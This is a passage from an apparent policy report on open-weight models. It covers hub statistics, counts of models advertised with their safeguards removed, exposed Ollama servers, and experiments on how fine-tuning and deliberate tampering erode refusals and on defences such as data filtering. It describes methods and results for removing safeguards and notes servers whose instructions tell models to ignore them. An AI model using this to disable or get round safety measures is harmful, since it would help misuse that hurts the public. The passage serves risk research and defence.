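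A large part of this growth is redistribution. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, reports 28,531 Qwen models converted to one popular compressed format, only 54 of them published by Qwen's team. If the total of 151,448 includes these conversions, they make up nearly a fifth of it, and copies in other compressed formats would add to that share. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, whose compressed version of Kimi K2.5 is typical of what it publishes. The 151,448 derivatives therefore include both models with new behaviour and repackaged copies of existing ones, and the total does not show how many there are of each.

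### How concentrated downloads are

People download very few of these models often. Hugging Face reported in March that the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. The 0.01% figure is correct for 200 models out of two million, but the claim as a whole is probably a misreading of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which four of the March report's authors also worked on.

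*Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the 49.6% figure for a larger group of models. It pools the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks. Because different models were popular at different times, the pooled list has 2,875 models, which together account for 49.6% of downloads. They were 0.15% of the 1.88 million models then on the hub, about fifteen times the share that Hugging Face gave. Nearly all of the 200 most downloaded models of the whole period would be on the pooled list, so by this count they must account for less than 49.6% of downloads.

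The corrected figure still shows an extremely uneven distribution, as do other counts. In the summer report, as relayed by 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of models (about 44,000 of 2.96 million) account for 99.2% of downloads. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* groups downloads by account instead of by model and finds that 50 accounts receive 80% of all downloads.

The details should be treated with caution because the counts conflict for models with few downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads each by August 2025. A year later, Hugging Face's summer report put 85.6% of models below 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves only about 426,000 at or above that level. A model's lifetime total cannot fall, so unless several hundred thousand of these models were removed from the hub, the two sources must count downloads differently.

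They could easily do so, because software triggers many downloads that no person asked for. The automatic tests of one widely used program repeatedly download a small, outdated model that hardly anybody uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts at most one download per user, per model, per day, and for its main results ignores downloads of models more than a year old. With the daily limit, the whole hub had 2.2 billion downloads in about five years. The AI Wire reports 1.55 billion downloads for a single small model in the first seven months of 2026. That model converts text into numbers for search engines and similar software, and programs probably account for most of its downloads.

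Even a perfect count of downloads would not measure use. One person can download a model and never run it, while a company can download it once and run it as a service for a million people. People can also copy a model between machines without downloading it from the hub again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* treats downloads as a rough guide to attention and reuse, and warns against using them as a measure of deployment or revenue.

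Most downloads are also of models that developer-focused laws were not written for. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of downloads and those with over 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. The most downloaded model in the census by Laufer and colleagues detects sexual images, which a website might use to moderate what its users post. Only a small part of the hub is relevant to the risks that worry regulators most, and popularity across the whole hub is a poor guide to what happens in that part.

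### Models with their safeguards removed

Some makers of derivative models deliberately train or edit out the refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts the models altered in this way on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026.

10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese and Japanese, that uploaders use to advertise models with safeguards removed. It also collected everything that 15 known, prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them into categories and rejected 30% as irrelevant. That left 3,471 original models with safeguards removed, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 merges and 178 harmful training datasets. At least 1,055 accounts had produced the original models.

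The originals make up about 0.13% of the roughly 2.6 million public models on Hugging Face in early March 2026, a total that assumes the hub grew steadily through the first part of the year. Originals, copies and merges together make up just under 0.5%. The share would be higher among models that write text, because image classifiers, for example, have no refusals to remove. The originals would be a little under 2% of the 191,072 fine-tuned models in the 2025 census, but the true figure is probably lower because the hub has grown since.

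The low share shows that most modifiers are doing something else, which matters for any proposal to put duties on all of them. It is a poor measure of the danger, which depends on what the models can do, and many of these are fairly weak. About 41% of the repositories hold models with three to eight billion weights, small enough to run on a good laptop and a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K2.5.

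People published about 89 originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once new software had made the work much easier. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. More than half of the originals from early 2026 came from people using that software, so the growth reflects lower skill requirements at least as much as higher demand.

The method has weaknesses that 10a Labs mostly acknowledges. No human checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so nobody knows how many models it misclassified or how many the search missed. The totals count repositories, so the same weights can be counted more than once. The study also relied on uploaders' descriptions and did not test whether each model would comply with harmful requests. Some models advertised as "uncensored" may still refuse many of them. The count probably also leaves out people who remove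 safeguards to commit crimes, since they have good reason to keep their models private, and people who weaken safeguards by accident, since they have no reason to mention it.

10a Labs cites two earlier counts similar in scale to its own. Sokhansanj found 8,608 such models in 2025 and reported that they complied with 74% of unsafe requests, which suggests that the label usually reflects how the models behave. Lin and colleagues used machine learning to extend a small set of known examples and counted about 11,000. The three studies define the category differently, so their totals don't show a trend, but they make it unlikely that 10a Labs's figure is off by a factor of ten for models advertised on Hugging Face.

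10a Labs then searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for software built on these models. It narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a model with its safeguards removed. General chatbots made up 37% of them, cybersecurity tools 16% and programs for processing documents another 16%. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

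The study classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, writing malicious software, or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises documents counts as ambiguous if it uses one of these models. A company defending its own network may also want a model that will discuss attacks.

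The malicious category is broad. Only nine repositories were dedicated generators of malicious software. Even if all 257 cybersecurity tools and all 92 sexual role-play and storytelling programs also counted as malicious, the total would be 358, so at least 53 of the 411 in the category must have been chatbots or something else. Published code is also not evidence that anyone used it. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 "stars" (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) between them, or about seven each. The 25% figure is best read as a rough estimate of how many makers openly advertised a harmful purpose, not of how much harm occurred.

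### Many makers, few repackagers

Production of models without safeguards is spread across many accounts. Of the accounts that produced originals, 61% published exactly one. A productive minority of 22 accounts made 31% of the originals, but a regulator who dealt with all 22 would have left more than two-thirds of those models untouched.

10a Labs counted at least 1,011 accounts that had repackaged models by posting compressed copies. That is about as many as the producers, but three of these accounts posted 52% of the copies, and one posted 36%. Two of the three identify with the same team, so a single group may be behind about 40% of all the copies in the study. Only 24% of the producers also repackage, so the two groups together have about 1,800 accounts. This is not a count of people, because an account can belong to a person, a team or an automated service, and one person can hold several.

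Some repackagers specialise in models without safeguards more than others. One of the three largest converts almost any model, and 10a Labs describes the account's 364 copies of models without safeguards as incidental to its output of over 26,000. (The study puts these copies at 6% of the account's output, but 364 out of 26,000 is about 1.4%, so its percentages for individual accounts need some caution.) Another of the three chose models whose names or descriptions advertised the missing safeguards. Its profile and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face. The fourth-largest, with 3% of the copies, is mlx-community, the group that reposted Kimi K2.5.

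Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the copies are also spread unevenly. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals average fewer than two.

A few groups also account for a large share of downloads among ordinary models. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, companies' share of downloads among the most popular models fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated users' share rose from 17% to 39%. But among models less than a year old, three groups that mainly convert other people's models into convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads. Many people now get an open-weight model from an intermediary that neither trained it nor changed what it does.

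The original models also come mostly from a few companies. Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba supplied those behind roughly three-quarters of the repositories that 10a Labs found. Oversight focused on developers therefore starts with a handful of firms, even for models that have lost their safeguards, although several of the original models are small enough to fall below the compute thresholds in current law. Applications have many little-known makers, but one family of modified models powers 30% of the applications, largely because a popular download service offers it by default.

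Critics are right that there is a long tail of people who modify models and build applications on them, but the tail is much shorter for those who train the original models and those who repackage the results. A rule for every modifier would have to apply to a thousand or more accounts just to cover models without safeguards, and most of those accounts posted one model and stopped. Regulating only the large repackagers would cover far more of the copies through far fewer accounts, but much of their work is automated, and others could take it over.

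## Scans and surveys of model hosts and deploying organisations

Counts of compressed model files don't show how many hosts there are, because a file does nothing until somebody runs it. Four groups run open-weight models: commercial services that run them for customers, large cloud companies, firms that use their own or rented machines, and individuals at home. The evidence is reasonable for the commercial services but very thin for individuals at home.

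### Commercial hosting services

Fireworks, which served Kimi K2.5 to Cursor, belongs to an industry of probably dozens of companies. The best evidence on its size comes from OpenRouter, which passes each request to a company running the requested model. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers. That count is a rough guide to the size of the industry because it includes closed developers such as Anthropic and omits hosts that sell only to their own customers.

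The same study analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic, without seeing the text of the requests. Open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025. The study's authors work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenRouter at least benefits when customers switch between many competing models. That interest matters more for how they interpret the share than for the share itself, which comes from traffic logs.

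On this platform, one modifier's models were used more than those of a company that trained its own. Models that TNG, a consultancy, made by merging DeepSeek models handled 1.13 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, while Moonshot AI's own models handled 0.92 trillion.

OpenRouter's traffic has since grown to 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, up from 7.18 trillion in a similar week a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A single DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion of those tokens, or 31%. The six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion, a little over half of the total.

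These totals rank models without showing who hosts them. DeepSeek sells access to its models and also publishes their weights, so a request for one of them might go to DeepSeek or to an unrelated company. The ranking adds the two together. OpenRouter also warns in *LLM Rankings* that tokens do not measure requests, users or spending, and that it leaves out requests customers keep private. Two of the ten most used models in early September were free versions, which people presumably use more casually than paid ones.

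A second intermediary, Vercel, publishes data on spending as well as tokens. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's service in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but accounted for only 14% of spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost about eight times as much on average, and the market share of open-weight models looks very different depending on whether it is measured in tokens or spending. Both intermediaries attract customers who shop around between models, so their figures probably overstate open-weight use among businesses generally.

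### Large clouds

There are only a few large cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei in China. It is harder to establish how much open-weight traffic they carry. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's data exclude this traffic, along with developers' own services, consumer apps and models that firms run on their premises.

A cloud company is the host when it sells ready-made access to an open-weight model, because it runs the model and handles every request. If it rents out a bare machine instead, the customer chooses the model and becomes the host. The cloud company then knows who is paying but may not know what is running. There are only a handful of large cloud companies, but a very large number of their customers could be hosting models this way.

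### Servers open to the internet

Internet scans are one way to find people who run models themselves. Ollama is a free program that downloads and runs open-weight models on a person's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to anyone on the internet. Censys' *Ollama Drama* notes that quick set-up guides have made such servers easier to start, and that security is often an afterthought.

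SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, searched for open Ollama servers over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) put China's share of these hosts at a little over 30%.

Far fewer servers were open at any one time. The scan found 36% of the hosts only once, while about 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of the 7.23 million observations. The scan averaged about 25,000 observations a day, so if it reached each server roughly daily, about that many were open on a typical day. Home connections may also have inflated the total host count, because internet providers often change a household's address and a scan can then count the same computer again as a new host.

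However, even 175,108 understates self-hosting, because the scan could not find anyone who left Ollama's default setting alone, as a careful user would, or anyone who used different software. It mostly counted people who had opened their servers by mistake or for convenience.

SentinelLABS grouped the hosts by type of network in two ways. In one grouping, 56% were on fixed telecom networks, which include household internet providers. In the other, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and another 32% were on the largest clouds. These shares would mean that between 56,000 and 98,000 hosts were on household-type connections, though small businesses use such connections too. About 56,000 more were on large clouds, where the cloud customer probably ran the model. SentinelLABS could not classify 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method.

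Most of these machines run small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, on 26% of hosts, and 72% of the formats observed store each weight in four bits. Almost half of the hosts advertised the ability to use tools, for example to run code or call other software, so a stranger who found one might be able to do more with it than generate text.

At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, had standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. This figure is weak evidence about how common such models are among people who host their own, because the scan could read only instructions that the server revealed and would have missed models whose makers had already trained out the refusals.

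SentinelLABS concludes that there is a "governance inversion", in which responsibility for running the models is spread over thousands of homes and small servers, while the models come from a few developers. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three families however the researchers counted. This partly supports critics of developer-focused oversight, since no authority could supervise each machine. It also adds to the case for starting with developers, because their releases determine what most of the machines run.

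### The memory needed for the largest models

A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. The amount needed is approximately

memory ≈ P × b

where P is the number of weights and b is the number of bytes used to store each one. A weight stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, and one stored in four bits takes half a byte.

Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model when it was released in July 2026, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Its 2.78 trillion weights would take up 1.39 terabytes at half a byte each. The published file is 1.56 terabytes because it stores some weights in 16 bits and includes scaling factors for the compressed ones.

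| Model | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | Smallest practical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 0.5 | 4 GB | A good laptop |
| 70 billion weights | 0.5 | 35 GB | A high-end workstation |
| Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion weights | About 0.6 | 600 GB | Three data-centre chips with 288 GB each |
| Kimi K3 as published | 0.56 | 1.56 TB | A server with eight such chips |
| Kimi K3 stored entirely in 16 bits | 2 | 5.56 TB | Three such servers |

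K3's design reduces the computation needed for each token but does little to reduce memory use. The model has 896 "experts", or groups of weights, and uses only 16 of them for any one token, which leaves about 104 billion weights active. The next token may need a different 16, so the machine has to keep all 896 in memory.

The chip maker AMD (2026) worked out how K3 fits on a server with eight of its largest chips, each with 288 gibibytes of memory (about 309 gigabytes). The weights take 191 gibibytes on each chip, and a conversation of a million tokens adds about 14 more. AMD ran the model on this server and checked that it answered a set of mathematics problems, but made no claims about speed. Eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips also have enough memory, but K3 needs sixteen of the earlier B200 chips, which have less memory each.

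Serving many customers takes considerably more hardware. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, and estimates that the hardware would cost over 17 million yuan (well over $2 million). The chips alone would draw close to 45 kilowatts, far more than the supply to an ordinary home. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens to use its own copy, so most small firms would have no financial reason to run theirs.

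The strongest models therefore have fewer possible hosts than small ones. According to 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, five hosting services outside China were ready to run K3 on the day Moonshot released its weights: Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean. Others could add it later, such as NVIDIA, which already offered K2.5. But an authority that wanted to know who was serving K3 to the public could start with a short list, which it could not do for a model that runs on a laptop.

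Some others can also afford to run K3. They can rent a suitable server by the hour, although this leaves a payment record with the cloud company. Unsloth's compressed version of K3 would fit in the ordinary memory of a large server, though it would run slowly. Running one private copy for a few tasks takes much less equipment than serving thousands of customers.

### American companies and Chinese models

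The most detailed recent evidence on deployers comes from Congress. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) concluded that these models are already widely used across the economy and that much of this use is hard to track. According to Smalley's (2026) summary of the findings, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well.

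The rental platform Airbnb, one of three companies the inquiry examined, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb therefore both modifies and deploys the model, and it also hosts the model if it controls the rented servers.

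DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. Replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months, but the company said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. The third company was Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Without a record of a sale or contract, their use of Chinese models is difficult to see from outside. The committees acknowledged that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

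The chairs have a stake in the question because they want Washington to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and support American alternatives. The press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) call the inquiry politically driven, but Global Times is a state newspaper with the opposite interest.

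The usage figures are more trustworthy than the framing, since they come from companies that had more reason to play down their use than to exaggerate it. They show that large American firms rely on Chinese open-weight models for routine work. They don't show how many firms do so, because the committees picked three companies instead of drawing a sample, and described them as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees also report that Chinese models received 41% of downloads on the leading model hub over the preceding year, but download counts are a weak measure of use.

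### Users and hosts that surveys miss

A questionnaire might also miss Chinese models, because respondents may not know which models are inside the products they use. Until an outside developer identified Kimi K2.5 as the base of Cursor's Composer 2, a bank whose programmers used the product could have answered, in good faith, that it used no Chinese models. The House chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help buyers answer such questions.

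Some figures are published without a sample or method. The News, for example, repeats an estimate that around 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese open-source models. The estimate may have begun as someone's impression of the start-ups they had met.

Scientists are easier to study because they usually name the models they use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that in published papers using several families of models, open-weight families made up 59.3% of the uses. Among papers that used only one family, 22.0% used Qwen. That was about half of the papers that chose an open-weight family, so open-weight models must have accounted for roughly 44% of single-family papers. Businesses may well use open weights less, because researchers often need to inspect or alter a model, which closed developers seldom allow.

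A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes adoption of open models as "inherently hard" to measure, since people can run them on their own equipment. Scans and traffic data miss firms that run models on internal networks, so outsiders learn what these firms use only if they choose to disclose it or an inquiry compels them to. The same is true of households that keep Ollama's default setting, which closes the server to outside connections. Someone who runs a small model at home to write fraudulent emails has no reason to change that setting, and surveys will miss them too.

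## Experiments on what fine-tuning does to safeguards and capabilities

Researchers can test a model in experiments before and after further training to see whether the modification makes it more dangerous, which counts of models and hosts cannot show. They have studied whether ordinary fine-tuning accidentally weakens safeguards, how much capability a modifier can add, and whether a developer can build safeguards that still work after release.

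### Accidental loss of safeguards

The best-known finding comes from Qi and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could train through OpenAI's servers. Training on common, harmless datasets made the models more likely to answer harmful requests, though training on harmful examples had a larger effect.

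*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations researchers have given for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. One is that refusal training is shallow, in that it mainly affects the first few words of a reply and depends on a small share of the weights, so later training for another purpose can disturb it. Another is that the original training used far more data than the refusal training, so the model easily returns to its earlier behaviour.

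The effect also appears in more recent experiments, but its size varies a great deal. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion weights on seven ordinary tasks. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the safety loss much larger in all three models and on most tasks. It usually improved task performance too, so a modifier who checks only task performance has a reason to choose the more damaging setting.

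How safe a model was before fine-tuning also mattered. On one benchmark, attacks on Mistral's model succeeded 65.5% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5. Mistral's model lost a good deal more safety even at the low learning rate. Earlier research had concluded that well-meaning modifiers were unlikely to make a model harmful. Zhang and colleagues dispute this and suggest that the earlier work used safer models and gentler settings. If so, both results could be right for the conditions tested.

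*SafeGene* (2026), which covers five model families and four ordinary tasks, reports that one average attack success rate rose from 32.21% to 39.91% after fine-tuning. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares published medical models with the general models they were built from. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than the general models, UltraMedical was consistently safer, and the result for MedGemma depended on the model's size.

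*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) also tested models that people had published on Hugging Face. Eight relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than that model, but the eight include Meta's own base version, from before Meta taught it to follow instructions, which scored 17.5 points lower. The other seven scored 3.1 points lower on average, and one model accounts for about two-thirds of that loss. Six of the seven were less safe than Meta's model, and the seventh was six points safer. The seven also lost an average of about nine points on general knowledge and reasoning, roughly three times their loss on safety.

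A second group, of four Qwen models, showed no average loss of safety. These samples suggest that a typical published fine-tune is only slightly less safe than its parent. They don't support a precise estimate for the whole hub, because they are small and not random, and they include some models whose makers weakened them on purpose.

Differences of a few points may also be partly noise. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that safety results varied surprisingly widely when they made trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A modifier who runs one safety test before fine-tuning and one afterwards could easily misjudge how safety changed.

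Deliberate tampering weakens safeguards much more than harmless fine-tuning does. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) scored models' replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Even the 0.35 is close to a worst case, because they tried 40 training set-ups for each type of change and reported the most harmful result that left the model useful.

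Someone who modifies a model and notices that its safeguards have been accidentally weakened can often repair them. Zhang and colleagues added safety examples equal to 1% of the training data. Llama 3's attack success rate averaged 59.23% across the seven tasks when they picked the examples at random, and 13.70% when they picked examples that addressed the model's particular weaknesses. Han and Takahashi built a small add-on file from the original Llama model that raised related models' safety scores by about 8.5 points without further training. A similar file for Qwen also improved safety, but with a sharper trade-off against general ability and willingness to answer harmless questions.

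These repairs work only if whoever modifies the model cooperates. Özcan and colleagues note that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards with minimal cost and effort. Most of the experiments used models with one to eight billion weights, so the size of the accidental effect in a much larger model like Kimi K2.5 is uncertain.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Modifiers can also make a model more capable, but a higher test score does not show how large an improvement is. Ten points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*, that deals with this problem by converting improvements into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a modification is

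gain = C₂ / C₁

where C₁ is the compute used to train the original model and C₂ is the compute that the developer would have needed to reach the improved score without the modification.

The model in the earlier example has 70 billion weights and took about 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Suppose a modifier uses 1% of that compute to fine-tune it and raises its score on a programming test from 40% to 50%. Suppose also that the developer would have needed 3.15×10²⁵ FLOP to reach 50% by training a larger model in the same way. The gain is then (3.15×10²⁵) / (6.3×10²⁴) = 5.

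These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a weakness in the EU's thresholds. The modifier stays far below the one-third threshold, and the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Yet on this test the modified model performs like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A gain of five in programming doesn't measure any change in biology ability, and fine-tuning often makes a model worse at other tasks, as it did with the Llama models on Hugging Face. Estimating C₂ requires a series of comparable models trained with different amounts of compute, which few people outside the large developers have.

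### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much capability someone could add by modifying it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not train a model of this quality from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools to make versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release these versions.

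They compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it was also below that level.

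The biology version could search the web. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's three other biology tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests, on which the model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. Most of the improvement over the original gpt-oss came from browsing the web and no longer refusing requests, so the extra training probably added little biological skill.

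Training in cybersecurity achieved even less. After training on 264 hacking puzzles, the model scored higher on a separate set of professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score remained below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, none of the models, including o3, completed an attack without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which OpenAI had already trained extensively. A modifier may therefore have less to add when the developer has trained these skills thoroughly. Cursor improved Kimi K2.5 much more, but its retraining was unusually extensive.

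According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the decision to release the weights depended on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions had not reached it. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests, and OpenAI published the weights.

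The study is a much better guide to risk than a test of the released model alone, which would mostly have measured its refusals. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, though outside groups gave feedback. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better training data or more elaborate tools might have made the fine-tuned model more capable. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

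Comparing each release with existing models can also miss gradual increases in risk. Developers could each release a model only slightly more capable than the last, until open-weight models reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to be the cause. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Their result also applies to one model from 2025, and is weak evidence about the more capable open-weight models that followed, such as Kimi K3.

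### Why removing knowledge differs from teaching refusal

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, describes an argument that safety training is often a "wrapper" around existing abilities. A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous pathogen may still have knowledge of it from its original training data, and a little further training can make that knowledge usable again.

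If the developer removes the relevant documents before training, an attacker has much less knowledge to recover from the model. The attacker must then find suitable material and train the model on it, which requires data and expertise as well as computing power.

Several research groups have tried to make refusals harder to remove, for example by simulating attacks during training. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with such defences. For every model, at least one form of tampering raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while leaving most of the model's ability intact. One defence, TAR, reduced the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone tampered with it.

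The creators of these defences have often reported much better results. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often claim defences can withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while other teams' tests found that the best withstand several hundred. The defences may still have some use against weaker threats. After the researchers adjusted one of them for a much milder attack, it reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it remained largely ineffective against the full attack.

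### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data without the text they had identified as related to biological threats. A program searched every document for suspicious terms. In one version of the process, a small AI model then reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The filtering used less than 1% of total training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

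The researchers then tried to teach the missing material to the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a defence the researchers had added after training. Data filtering can therefore protect against both careless and hostile modification, at least for this kind of knowledge.

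This is still a modest barrier in absolute terms. The hostile training took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips and used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be harder to obtain than computing power. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 creating the relatively harmless dataset and tests that the team used, and a truly dangerous dataset would probably require rarer expertise. The team did not test how much the difficulty of obtaining such data would slow an attacker.

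Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Adding a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood both hostile training and supplied documents. This weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, because a person could look it up without the model.

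The method also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Models can learn to produce abuse or comply with harmful requests without any rare facts, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text did not consistently make models harder to corrupt. Cybersecurity is probably difficult too, because OpenAI's results suggest that hacking ability depends heavily on general computer skills, which a developer cannot remove without making the model much less useful.

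Partly filtering a model's training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction, and found no clear difference in biology ability.

### Newer results from 2026

Two more recent studies used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. In their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine by the equivalent of a 7,000-fold increase in the compute needed, which is roughly the reverse of a compute-equivalent gain. This figure measures how poor the model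 is at medicine after its original training, not how long the protection lasts under fine-tuning.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data. Normal training steps adjust a model's weights to make the next token in a text more likely. After every 50 of these steps, they added one that made text from some of the removed documents less likely. To test durability directly, they then counted how much medical text it took to bring each protected model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

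| Protection in a model with about one billion weights | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filtering, then an "unlearning" method after training | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20× |

The advantage of suppression grew from about 3× in the smallest model, with 113 million weights, to 20× in the largest. This is encouraging, since many proposed defences don't improve as models grow. But further training undid every method. The 2.09 million tokens are equivalent in length to perhaps fifteen novels, or 0.01% of the text used to train the model. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject that the researchers wanted it to retain.

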